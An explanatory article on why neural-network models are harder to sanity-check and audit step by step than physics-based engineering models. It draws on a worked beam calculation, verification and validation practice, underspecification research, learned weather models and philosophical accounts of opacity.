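# Why machine-learning models are harder to sanity-check and audit step by step than traditional engineering models

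## What engineers check in a model, and how a learned model differs

Engineers and scientists use mathematical models to predict how physical systems behave, such as how far a floor beam will sag, how neutrons will spread through a reactor core, or where a storm will move. For most of the history of computing, these models were physics-based. People wrote equations from known laws, such as the balance of forces, and every variable stood for a named physical quantity. A learned model is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps inputs to outputs. A computer fits the rule to a body of data by adjusting its parameters.

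A physics-based calculation produces intermediate quantities, which are values between input and output that have a known meaning and that an engineer can compare with an independent expectation. The engineer can use them for a sanity check, a quick test of whether a result is plausible. With more time, the engineer can go through the calculation stage by stage to find where an error came in (intermediate-result auditing). A neural network also computes many numbers on the way to its answer, but nobody assigned them a meaning, so an engineer cannot check them in the same way.

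### One beam, calculated two ways

The beam spans 6 m and is simply supported, meaning that its two supports leave its ends free to rotate. It carries 10 kN per metre of its length, as it would if it held up a strip of floor 2 m wide loaded at 5 kN per square metre. The stiffness of its steel, called Young's modulus (E), is 200 GPa. The second moment of area (I), which measures how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending, is 3,000 cm⁴. The section modulus, which converts bending into stress, is 300 cm³.

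The engineer first calculates the support reactions. The total load is 10 × 6 = 60 kN, and its centre is 3 m from either end. To keep the beam from turning about its left support, the right support must push up with a force R such that R × 6 = 60 × 3, so R is 30 kN. The left support carries the other 30 kN.

The engineer next calculates the bending moment, the turning effect that the beam has to resist at each point along its length. It is zero at the ends, which rotate freely, and largest in the middle. To find the largest value, the engineer considers the left half of the beam as if it were cut at the middle. The left reaction, 3 m from the cut, turns this half one way, and the 30 kN of load on it, centred 1.5 m from the cut, turns it back, so the bending moment there is 30 × 3 − 30 × 1.5 = 45 kNm. *Simply supported beam* (2023), a worked example from the University of British Columbia,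 follows the same steps in symbols and gets wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L the span. Dividing 45 kNm by the section modulus gives a peak stress of 150 MPa. For the deflection, the engineer uses a standard table such as *Slopes and Deflections of Beams*, which gives 5wL⁴/384EI for this case, or 28 mm.

Suppose the engineer mistypes the load as 1 kN/m, or enters the load correctly but types I with an extra zero, as 30,000 cm⁴.

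| Quantity | Correct input | Load typed as 1 kN/m | I typed as 30,000 cm⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each support reaction | 30 kN | 3 kN | 30 kN |
| Peak bending moment | 45 kNm | 4.5 kNm | 45 kNm |
| Peak stress | 150 MPa | 15 MPa | 150 MPa |
| Deflection at mid-span | 28 mm | 2.8 mm | 2.8 mm |

The load slip leaves the calculation consistent with itself. The reactions add up to 6 kN, the same as the load entered in the model, so comparing those two figures would not reveal the mistake. The engineer can catch it by comparing the reactions with a separate calculation of the load. Twelve square metres of floor at 5 kN per square metre come to 60 kN, about six tonnes, whereas 6 kN is the weight of eight people. MasterSeries' *Verifying the results of an FE analysis*, a manual for structural software, lists this comparison first among its checks and says that a reasonable estimate of the load is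 usually good enough.

All of this happens before anyone judges the deflection. That order helps because 2.8 mm is plausible for a rather stiff beam. Building codes commonly cap deflection at a fraction of the span, and a cap of 1/400 would allow 15 mm here, so the mistyped beam passes easily even though the real one fails.

Suppose a neural network trained on a few thousand past designs does the calculation instead. It takes span, load and second moment of area as inputs, and predicts mid-span deflection to within a few per cent. For a load of 1 kN/m it returns about 2.8 mm, which is the right answer for the beam as described. But it gives no reactions, moment or stress, so nothing in the output would strike the engineer as odd. The engineer could proofread the input or work out the reactions by hand. That takes a minute for one beam, but doing it for a whole building is much of the work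 that the network was supposed to save.

In the last column of the table, the final answer is again 2.8 mm, but the reactions, moment and stress are all correct, so the error must be in a number that only the deflection formula uses, either E or I. The value of I looks suspicious. In a symmetrical section, I divided by the section modulus is half the depth, so 30,000/300 implies a beam 2 m deep. Finding which step or input caused an error is called localisation. AFGC, the French civil engineering association, describes a similar pattern in its modelling guidance. In a structure made of one material, a wrong Young's modulus can distort the deformations without affecting the stresses, whereas in a structure of several materials it affects every result. The network outputs 2.8 mm for both slips, so its output can't show which one occurred.

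### The ordinary checks

Engineers have a small stock of such tests, and each catches a different sort of fault.

Checking units means confirming that both sides of a formula have the same units. In the deflection formula 5wL⁴/384EI, the numerator is in newtons per metre times metres to the fourth, and the denominator is in newtons per square metre times metres to the fourth. Dividing them leaves metres, the correct unit for a deflection. If someone misremembered L⁴ as L³, the result would have no units. The check also catches millimetres mixed with metres, but not a wrong pure number, such as 348 instead of 384, or a load typed as 1 instead of 10.

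In an order-of-magnitude check, the engineer judges whether the size of the answer is believable. According to AFGC, displacements in ordinary elastic calculations must be small compared with the structure, and 28 mm is about 1/200 of the span. If a unit error had produced 28 m, anyone would have noticed. But the check depends on the engineer's sense of what is normal, so a tenfold error that makes the beam look stiffer and safer can go unnoticed. NASA's (2024) standard for models and simulations recommends training the people who build and run them to recognise unrealistic results. The investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 called for better development, documentation and operation of simulations, and NASA (2026) traces its modelling handbook to that investigation.

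Engineers check equilibrium in two ways. First, they check whether the forces in the model balance each other. In a worked example from COMSOL, a maker of simulation software, two opposed loads should cancel, and the largest leftover force is about a thousandth of a newton. A large leftover would point to a fault in the solution. Second, they compare the reactions with an independent estimate of the load. The second check is the one that catches the 1 kN/m slip, along with forgotten loads and loads pointing the wrong way. LUSAS's *Basic checks for your model* suggests doing it for every load case, since the total load is usually easy to work out. AFGC also has the engineer look at how the reactions divide among the supports. A support that blocks movement but carries no force needs an explanation, which is often just symmetry.

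Limiting cases are inputs for which engineers know the answer in advance. A beam with no load must have zero deflection. If the span doubles and the load per metre stays the same, the deflection must grow sixteenfold, because it is proportional to the fourth power of the span. Eightfold growth would mean the model has the wrong exponent.

Symmetry provides a similar check. An evenly loaded, uniform beam must have equal reactions and a deflected shape that mirrors itself about the middle. If the model's results don't show this, a support or a load is probably in the wrong place. A more precise check is to remove the load from the right half of the beam. The sag in the middle must then fall from 28 mm to exactly 14 mm, because each half of the load contributes equally to it. The beam-table formula for the half-loaded case, 5wL⁴/768EI, gives the same result.

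A hand calculation replaces the problem with a simpler one. If the whole 60 kN sat at mid-span, the deflection would be PL³/48EI, with P the total load, or 45 mm. Spreading the load out can only reduce that, so any answer above 45 mm is wrong. Engineers use the same kind of check on finite-element models of large structures. In these models, software divides the structure into many small pieces and solves for all of them together. AFGC recommends building a second, much smaller model out of simple bars to check that the large one is roughly right. When results don't match what users expected, LUSAS advises them to ask whether the model or their own expectations need further scrutiny.

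Several of these tests also work on the beam network. Anyone can set the load to zero or double the span and check the output. Checking equilibrium is impossible, because the network outputs no reactions to add up.

### Verification and validation

Quick checks like these are part of a more formal practice called verification and validation. For a simulation, verification means showing that the program solves the stated equations correctly, and validation means showing that the model matches the real system well enough for its intended use. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as "solving the equations correctly" and "solving the correct equations". NASA's official definitions are broader. Verification concerns whether a model complies with its own specifications, including its mathematical ones,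 and validation concerns how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses.

The beam shows how a model can pass one check and fail the other. A program that returns 28 mm has solved the beam equation correctly. But if heavy bolts on site hold both ends rigid, the beam will deflect only a fifth as much, under 6 mm. Checking the program's arithmetic would not reveal the error. Someone has to load the beam and measure its deflection, or at least inspect the bolts.

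*Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), divides verification further. Code verification runs the program on a problem with a known solution. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the case of interest, where the exact answer is unknown, commonly by repeating the calculation on finer grids and checking whether the result settles. ASME stresses that validation data must reflect the situations in which the model will be used, such as rush hour rather than a quiet Sunday morning for a traffic model.

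Engineers can validate a learned model much as they would a traditional one, by comparing its predictions with measurements. Verification carries over poorly, because a network fitted to measurements has no stated equations to solve. If a network imitates an existing simulation (a surrogate model), the simulation can serve as a reference, but agreement on a few cases is not enough to verify the network. Jakeman and colleagues find that solution verification for learned scientific models currently consists only of evaluating the trained model on data held back from training. They judge this insufficient because it doesn't show how the error would change with more data or a larger model.

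Engineers and machine-learning developers also use the word "validation" differently. In machine learning, "validation data" usually means data that developers use to choose settings such as the size of the network. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, note the oddity that developers "validate" the finished model, in something like the engineer's sense, on a different portion of the data, called the testing data. A network's good performance on its validation set is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem to an engineer.

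### What happens inside a neural network

The two kinds of model differ first in how people build them. Jakeman and colleagues use the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as an example. A physics-based modeller starts from equations for the flow of ice and chooses a numerical method to solve them. Someone building a learned model starts from pairs of inputs and outputs and adjusts a network until it reproduces them. In this example, the inputs are ice thickness and friction, and the output is the glacier's speed. The pairs may themselves come from running a physics-based model many times.

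Wu and colleagues describe a network small enough to examine part by part. It predicts the neutron flux, roughly the density of neutron traffic, along a fuel assembly in SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. Its inputs are the position of the control rods and the height along the assembly, and its outputs are the expected reading of a detector and the uncertainty of that reading.

Between inputs and outputs lie three layers of 247, 322 and 486 nodes. Each node does one small sum. It multiplies every number arriving from the layer before by a weight, adds the products together with a constant known as the bias, and passes the total on, replacing it with zero if it is negative. For a node in the first layer, with inputs x₁ and x₂, that is

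a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

The result, a, is an activation. All the activations at one stage, such as the 247 numbers leaving the first layer, make up the network's latent state at that stage. The weights and biases are the parameters. If each node takes input from every node in the previous layer, as is usual, this network has close to 239,000 parameters and computes 1,055 activations for each prediction. The beam calculation had three kinds of number between input and output: reactions, moment and stress.

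Parameters stay fixed once training is over, while activations change with every input. Training begins with random parameters and proceeds by small corrections. The computer runs some examples through the network and scores the outputs with a loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. A common choice is the mean squared error,

loss = (1/N) Σ (prediction − measurement)²,

taken over N examples; Wu and colleagues used a variant that also penalises badly judged uncertainty. The computer then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each one a little in the helpful direction. For the SAFARI-1 network it did this with 128 examples at a time and went through the whole data set 1,000 times. Because the start is random and the loss has many separate valleys, another run can settle on different parameters.

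The result was good by the usual measure, since the predictions closely followed the measured flux, including its rises and falls along the assembly. But the loss compares only the final output with a measurement, so nothing in the training procedure pushes any of the 1,055 activations towards being a temperature, a neutron count or any other named quantity. If one of them were 0.6, a reactor physicist would have no grounds for saying it should have been 0.5.

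The fitted rule also depends on where the data lie. In SAFARI-1's historical records, the control rods had covered only about 100 mm of their 600 mm range, and unevenly. The network will still return a number for a position outside that band. Wu and colleagues describe a learned model as essentially interpolating its training cases, and list prediction outside the training range among the major concerns. The beam formula also has limits, since it assumes a slender beam, small deflections and steel that returns to its original shape when unloaded. But those limits follow from the formula's derivation, and an engineer can look them up.

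### Two kinds of weather model

In weather forecasting, unlike in most other fields, physics-based and learned models predict the same quantities for the same places every day, and forecasters can measure each model's errors against the actual weather within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds.

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre produces this estimate, called the analysis, by blending readings from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with an earlier short-range forecast. The physics-based model then divides the atmosphere into cells and applies the laws of motion, heat and moisture to each, advancing minutes at a time. Its variables at every step are wind, temperature, pressure and humidity, and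 a modeller can check how much of a temperature change in a given hour came from sunlight and how much from condensing water.

GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, can start from the same kind of analysis. Its developers trained it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, taking forty steps to produce a ten-day forecast. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes the structure of GraphCast and two other learned models, Aurora and ArchesWeather. In all three, an encoder turns the weather into a latent state, a series of processor blocks transforms that state, and a decoder turns the result back into weather.

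A forecaster who distrusts day seven of a GraphCast forecast can inspect the earlier steps, because the model produces a full map of named quantities for every six hours. These maps may show that a storm took a wrong turn on day three. The forecaster can't inspect how the model got from one map to the next in the same way, because there are only latent states between the encoder and the decoder.

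Learned models are meanwhile taking on more of the work. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, reports that ECMWF has begun issuing experimental machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Another ECMWF project, AI-DOP, now coming into real-time use, forecasts directly from observations without relying on an analysis. The analysis is an intermediate quantity, a picture of the present atmosphere that forecasters can check against thermometer readings. With AI-DOP, forecasters lose that check too.

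## Why a network's internal numbers cannot be checked in the same way

Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can see its whole calculation, although people often call these networks black boxes. The owner of the SAFARI-1 reactor network can print all 1,055 activations for any prediction, along with every weight and bias, and redo each sum on a pocket calculator. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that a prediction may take millions of computations, but all of them are explicit and a computer could print them out. Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, calls deep learning a "number-crunching white box". People who use a network only through a company's website can't see its activations, but even with access, an engineer would have nothing to compare the numbers with.

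### What makes an intermediate quantity checkable

The bending moment in the beam example, 45 kNm, is useful to a checker for three reasons. It has a known meaning, the turning effect at the middle of the beam. It has an expected value that the checker can work out independently by hand from the load and the supports. It also has a known role in producing the output. The stress is the moment divided by the section modulus, so an error in the moment produces an error in the stress.

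A quantity can have some of these properties without the others. An engineer knows what the pressure at a point in an unfamiliar turbulent flow means, but may have little idea how large it should be. Or a program might look up the deflection in a stored table and calculate the bending moment separately, just for a report. The moment has a meaning and an expected value, but a correct moment is no evidence that the deflection is right, because the program didn't use the moment to find the deflection.

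Activations have no assigned meaning. Panda (2021), in *Machine Learning for Naval Architecture, Ocean and Marine Engineering*, observes that every term in a physics-based model has a physical meaning, and that learned models do not allow this kind of understanding. This overstates the case for some physics-based models, but it is true of the beam example. An engineer can still validate a learned model by comparing its predictions with measurements, so Panda goes too far in arguing that the lack of transparency rules out validation.

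Finding an expected value is also difficult. An engineer could record one activation over all the training data and find that it always lay between 0 and 0.3. A value of 0.6 would then be a sign that the current input is unusual. But the range comes from the network itself, so the engineer can't use it to check whether the network was calculating the right thing. The expected bending moment, by contrast, comes from the balance of forces, which doesn't depend on the program.

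An engineer can partly check an activation's role in the calculation. The engineer knows exactly how it enters the next layer, and can set it to zero, rerun the rest of the network and see how much the output changes. But the result applies only to that input. Because a node outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, an activation may strongly affect the output for one input and have no effect for another. In the beam formula, by contrast, the moment divided by the section modulus gives the stress for every load, as long as the steel stays elastic.

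### Why training leaves the numbers without names

The loss compares only the final output with a measurement, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss even if their internal calculations differ. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which favours some internal arrangements over others, but small weights are not necessarily meaningful.

A network with two internal nodes is enough to show the problem. Suppose the beam carries a floor load, a, of 6 kN/m along its whole length and a crowd load, b, of 4 kN/m on its right half only. From the earlier figures, each kN/m of floor load adds 2.8 mm to the sag in the middle, and each kN/m of crowd load adds 1.4 mm. For simplicity, the nodes leave negative sums as they are.

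| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First node | a = 6 | a + 3b = 18 |
| Second node | b = 4 | a − b = 2 |
| Output (mm) | 2.8 × 6 + 1.4 × 4 = 22.4 | 1.05 × 18 + 1.75 × 2 = 22.4 |

The two networks agree for every floor and every crowd because 1.05(a + 3b) + 1.75(a − b) multiplies out to 2.8a + 1.4b. Measurements of sag therefore can't distinguish them. In network A the activations are loads that an engineer could check against the drawings. In network B they are 18 and 2, but no part of the beam carries 18 or 2 kN/m.

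Replacing a and b with the new pair is a change of coordinates, and infinitely many other changes would work as well. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which learned representations fall into classes whose members differ internally but give the same chosen outputs. Engineers also change coordinates, for instance when they measure stresses along tilted axes, but they write down the conversion so that anyone can convert back.

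In a network that replaces negative sums with zero, mixing two nodes in this way would usually change the output. But the output stays the same if we double all the weights into a node, along with its bias, and halve the weights out of it, or if we swap two nodes together with their connections. A layer of n nodes has n! possible orders, which, as Søgaard points out, is already more than 3.5 million when n is 10. For the 247 nodes in the first layer of the SAFARI-1 network, the number has 486 digits. An auditor therefore cannot infer what node 112 does in one trained copy from what node 112 does in another.

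Network B also shows how information can be spread across several activations. Neither activation gives the crowd load by itself, but anyone who knows the formulas can recover it by subtracting the second activation from the first and dividing by four. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which combination to look for, or whether a suitable one exists. Researchers have developed methods of searching for such combinations, with some success.

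*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this difference in two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so plotting any node's activation at every pixel gives a picture of what that node does. One network came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment that evolved networks through an open-ended search. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by the usual method to reproduce the finished skull.

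The two skulls matched, but the pictures from the internal nodes looked radically different. The evolved network mostly kept separate features of the image in separate parts, while the trained one held information about a single feature in disconnected pieces, each mixed with other features. Varying the evolved network's weights also gave far more coherent variations on the image. A tidy solution therefore existed, but training on the output alone did not find it. These are toy networks that each produce a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that every network trained in the usual way must turn out like this.

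Hill argues that searching a network for nodes that match human concepts is misguided. People looking inside a dog classifier hope to find nodes for a wet nose, ears and fur, but they may themselves recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of the head, without being able to say so. The argument is weaker for engineering, because the supports of a beam carry definite forces whether or not anyone names them, whereas there is no agreed list of the features that make a dog. Even so, a network can predict how far the beam sags without calculating those forces.

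### Equal scores, different behaviour

Networks A and B give the same answer for every load, so someone who needs only the sag can use either. The choice between models matters more when they agree on the data developers test them with but disagree on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such a procedure has no way to select the model that will work in new conditions.

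Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with no neural network. Its two parameters are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.1 both when β is 0.2 and D is 10 and when β is 0.6 and D is 2, so the two versions fit the early counts equally well.

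The two versions diverge later. The largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is about 15% for the first version and 1.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and which forecast the fitting procedure returned depended on its initial guess for D.

So a model with named parameters can still be underspecified, but measuring those parameters directly can resolve the problem. Doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious. If the answer is about ten days, the second version is wrong, however well it fits the case counts. A network's weights can't be checked this way because none of them stands for a quantity that a doctor could measure.

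D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They then tested the copies on ordinary images, artificially damaged images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in more varied settings.

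| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

All the copies did worse on damaged images, but by different amounts. The spread in their scores was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The test set has 50,000 images, so chance differences between images would account for only about 0.2 points of that spread. A copy's score on ordinary images barely helped predict its score on damaged ones. Two copies with nearly equal accuracy also gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

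A larger classifier, trained on far more images, reached 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Accuracy across its 30 copies also varied by only 0.1 points on those photographs, but by 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual test set, and this was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The evidence that copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in how well they handled particular skin types was weaker. The variation stood out for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

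They also made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the versions differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

These models are small and old by current standards, and later work suggests that larger models' predictions, at least, depend less on the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models' next-word predictions differ when only the seed differs. The predictions first became more alike during training, then diverged sharply, then slowly came together again in all but the smaller models. This last stage was faster in larger models.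 Predictions also agreed more for common words than for rare ones.

Models that behave similarly can still differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how copies of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, learn to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly in every copy. But the most important attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, were in different layers. An auditor who had found the mechanism in one copy would have to search for it again in the next.

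In climate modelling, a network that scores better on stored data can make a simulation less stable. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks to replace the part of a climate model that handles clouds, turbulence and radiation below the scale of its grid. They tested each network on stored data, then connected it to the climate model for a simulated year. In the connected simulation, the network's output changes the conditions it receives at the next half-hour step, so small errors can build up until the simulation crashes. Removing a training technique that randomly switches off nodes reduced the error on stored data and in the connected simulation but made crashes more likely. The networks differed in size and settings as well as in their random starts, so this is not a pure test of underspecification.

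In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can be equally accurate, which he called the Rashomon effect. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a blog post on interpretable models, Jessica quotes a colleague's hopeful view that when several readable models predict equally well, subject specialists can sometimes spot which ones are less likely to hold up on new data. An epidemiologist can make that judgement from β and D, but not from 239,000 unlabelled weights.

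### Is size or missing meaning to blame?

Søgaard rejects the view that networks are opaque because their internal numbers have no defined meaning. He separates two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. He then considers five properties that people have blamed for opacity.

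His test starts with a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short set of nested if-then rules). He adds one property and asks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is enough to cause opacity.

| Property | What it means in a network | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
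| Continuity | Calculation with continuous values rather than discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs that do not change in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Parameters without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches, in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to matter |

A decision tree with a million rules is too large for anyone to follow, so size alone can make a model's predictions opaque. Size alone doesn't make training opaque, because each rule may still be easy to derive from the data. Small decision trees are nonlinear, and they can split people by continuous variables such as height and age and still be easy to understand. Søgaard also points out that a node's nonlinear rule resembles a simple tax system, in which no tax is due until income passes a threshold. Incremental training affects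 only the history of a model. Even in a network with two parameters, the values may depend on thousands of examples, seen in an order that nobody recorded.

A complete record of training might not help much. Søgaard thinks it would make the process accessible, though summarising it would be hard. But Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even designers with full access to the learning process often do not understand it. They compare training to complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, just as a small difference in where a ball sits on the ridge of a roof can decide which side it rolls down. Each update also depends on the effects of earlier ones, and the result is sensitive to the training data. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be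 unavoidable.

Søgaard's most contentious claim is a reply to Landgrebe and Smith, whom he quotes as arguing that networks are opaque because "there is no inherent meaning to the hidden nodes". He says a node combining two inputs is no more complicated than mass, which is volume multiplied by density. When a node combines too many inputs to understand, he says, size is again the cause. He knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, but doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only cause.

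Mass is a convenient example because it has a name, a unit and scales to measure it with, whereas the first node of network B, a + 3b, has none of these. Even so, Søgaard is right about opacity as he defines it, because with two nodes and known weights, anyone can explain why the output is 22.4 mm.

But explaining an output is different from checking an intermediate value. The engineer can recompute the node as 6 + 3 × 4 = 18, but this confirms only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly. If faulty training had produced a + 2b instead of a + 3b, the node would be 14. The engineer could not tell from that value alone that anything was wrong, because no law of statics requires the node to be 18. The engineer would have to judge the network by its final output.

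A finite-element model of a bridge may calculate a million displacements, far too many for anyone to follow, but an engineer can still check the one at mid-span against a hand calculation. A large network is also too big for anyone to take in as a whole, but engineers cannot spot-check part of it because its internal numbers do not have individual meanings.

Shrinking a network would not be enough to let an engineer check it like a traditional model. Søgaard notes that developers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000. Even a network small enough to follow would lack intermediate values that an engineer could check against physics.

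### What verification loses

Engineers also have ways of finding faults in a program without inspecting each step. The most exacting, the method of manufactured solutions, starts from an answer and works back to the problem. For a beam, the equation is EI u″″ = w, where u is the deflection at each point, u″″ is u differentiated four times along the length, and w is the load. The tester picks any convenient deflection that fits the supports, such as u = 10 sin(πx/L) mm, and uses the equation to find the load that would cause it, w = EI(π/L)⁴ × 10 sin(πx/L). The tester then gives the program this load and compares the deflection it computes with the original sine curve. The load doesn't have to be one that a real floor would carry, because its only purpose is to have an exact answer.

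The program divides the beam into short pieces, so it will not match the curve perfectly. But the error should shrink at a predictable rate as the pieces get shorter. If h is the length of a piece, the error is roughly Chᵖ, where C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. Suppose the largest error is 0.04 mm with 20 pieces and 0.01 mm with 40. Halving the mesh has divided the error by four, and

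p = log₂(0.04/0.01) = 2.

If mathematicians have proved that the method is of order 2, the program has passed, and 80 pieces should reduce the error to 0.0025 mm. Suppose instead that a programmer has mishandled one of the supports, and the error falls only from 0.04 to 0.02 mm. The observed order is then 1, so something is wrong even though an error of 0.02 mm looks excellent. Either the program has a bug or the mesh is still too coarse for the expected rate to appear.

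For a real structure, the exact answer is unknown, but engineers can use the same rate to estimate the remaining error. If a coarse mesh gives a deflection of 12.04 mm and one twice as fine gives 12.01 mm, the difference is 0.03 mm. At order 2, the error on the fine mesh should be a third of that difference, or 0.01 mm, so the best estimate is 12.00 mm. This technique is called Richardson extrapolation. A third mesh can confirm that the results are converging at order 2.

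Neural networks mostly lack what these tests require. Jakeman and colleagues point out that mathematicians know convergence rates for networks only in special cases. Networks also have no general equivalent of halving the mesh. A developer can add data, widen the layers or add more of them, but no standard procedure specifies how to change these together. And the error often stops falling because training has settled in one of the loss's many local minima, so a plateau does not necessarily indicate a programming mistake.

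Suppose a developer doubles the training data for the beam network and the error falls from 0.04 to 0.03 mm. Without a theoretical rate, nobody can tell whether the error fell by as much as it should have. The same figures could come from a correct program or from one that reads a tenth of the loads in the wrong units.

Some learned models are easier to check than networks. Jakeman and colleagues list several with enough theory for convergence tests, including Gaussian processes, which interpolate statistically between known points, and polynomial chaos expansions, which fit polynomials to uncertain inputs. A computer can also solve the polynomial-fitting problem to within rounding error, so training adds no random variation of its own.

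For networks without such theory, Jakeman and colleagues recommend measuring convergence anyway. For instance, if quadrupling the data halves the error, the network is improving at the rate typical of random sampling, which helps a developer judge whether to enlarge the network. They also propose repeating the training with different data samples, random seeds and starting weights, and reporting how much the error varies.

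Another of their tests resembles a manufactured solution. The developer gives a network random weights and uses it to generate artificial data, so the right output for every input is known. The developer then trains a fresh network on the data and checks whether it recovers the original's outputs. Jakeman and colleagues also allow comparing the parameters, but for neural networks it is safer to compare outputs, since a perfect copy may have its nodes in a different order. A failure suggests a problem in the code, the training or the amount of data. If the test succeeds, the procedure can learn a rule of that kind, though the rule may be simpler or more complicated than the behaviour of a real beam.

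The developer should then repeat the sensitivity tests on realistic problems, using data kept separate from training. If trying many network sizes would take too many resources, Jakeman and colleagues advise concentrating on the network size and amount of data intended for actual use. The choice of test data matters just as much. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 would have passed a test of sensitivity to the random seed on ordinary photographs, with a spread of 0.1 points. Much larger differences appeared only when the researchers damaged the images.

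## Whether engineering simulations are really more transparent

The beam is an easy case for physics-based modelling because one person can do the whole calculation in a few minutes. Industrial simulations can take billions of steps. Their developers often adjust individual components until the overall output fits observations, and engineers do not always check the intermediate quantities available in the software. A sceptic could conclude that a large simulation is in practice about as opaque as a neural network, and that physics-based models are more transparent only in textbook examples.

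### Too many steps to follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are roughly everything about the process that bears on whether to believe the result. The opacity is essential if no human being could ever know them all. A large finite-element model is opaque in this sense to everyone who uses it, simply because of its size. Søgaard made the same argument about decision trees.

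Humphreys also described such processes as too fast for people to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed doesn't matter, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, and anyone can examine it afterwards. The problem is the length of the record. At one step a second, a person would need 32 years to read a billion steps, and would then know only how the program had handled one input.

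But an engineer can still spot-check a large finite-element model by imagining any piece cut free, as with the left half of the beam, and checking whether the forces on the cut faces balance the load on that piece. This takes the same effort whether the model has a thousand other pieces or a million, and there is no such test for a network's activations.

Sampling can still miss a local error. If the forces are wrong at one location in a hundred, twenty random spot checks have only an 18% chance of catching an error. Engineers do better by checking the places where a failure is most likely or would be most serious, but they have to know where those are.

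### Parts that are tuned together

A spot check can also show that a number is wrong without showing which part of the program caused the error. Climate models are the standard example. They calculate the large-scale movement of air and water from physical laws, but clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a grid cell need separate sub-models, and modellers adjust some of the parameters to fit observations. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to say how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures, an ability they call analytic understanding.

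O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. The sub-models interact throughout a run, so none produces a finished result that a modeller could assess separately. Programmers add kludges, which are fixes that make the model work but have no theoretical justification. Modellers then build later parts around earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the early choices hard to remove. As a result, observations test only the model as a whole, which philosophers call confirmation holism.

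Holism causes the most trouble when errors cancel. Suppose a model's clouds reflect 2 watts per square metre too much sunlight, and its modellers unknowingly compensate by making the ground too dark, so it reflects 2 watts too little. The total agrees with satellite measurements. If someone later corrects the clouds, the total becomes wrong, and the better cloud sub-model seems to have made the model worse.

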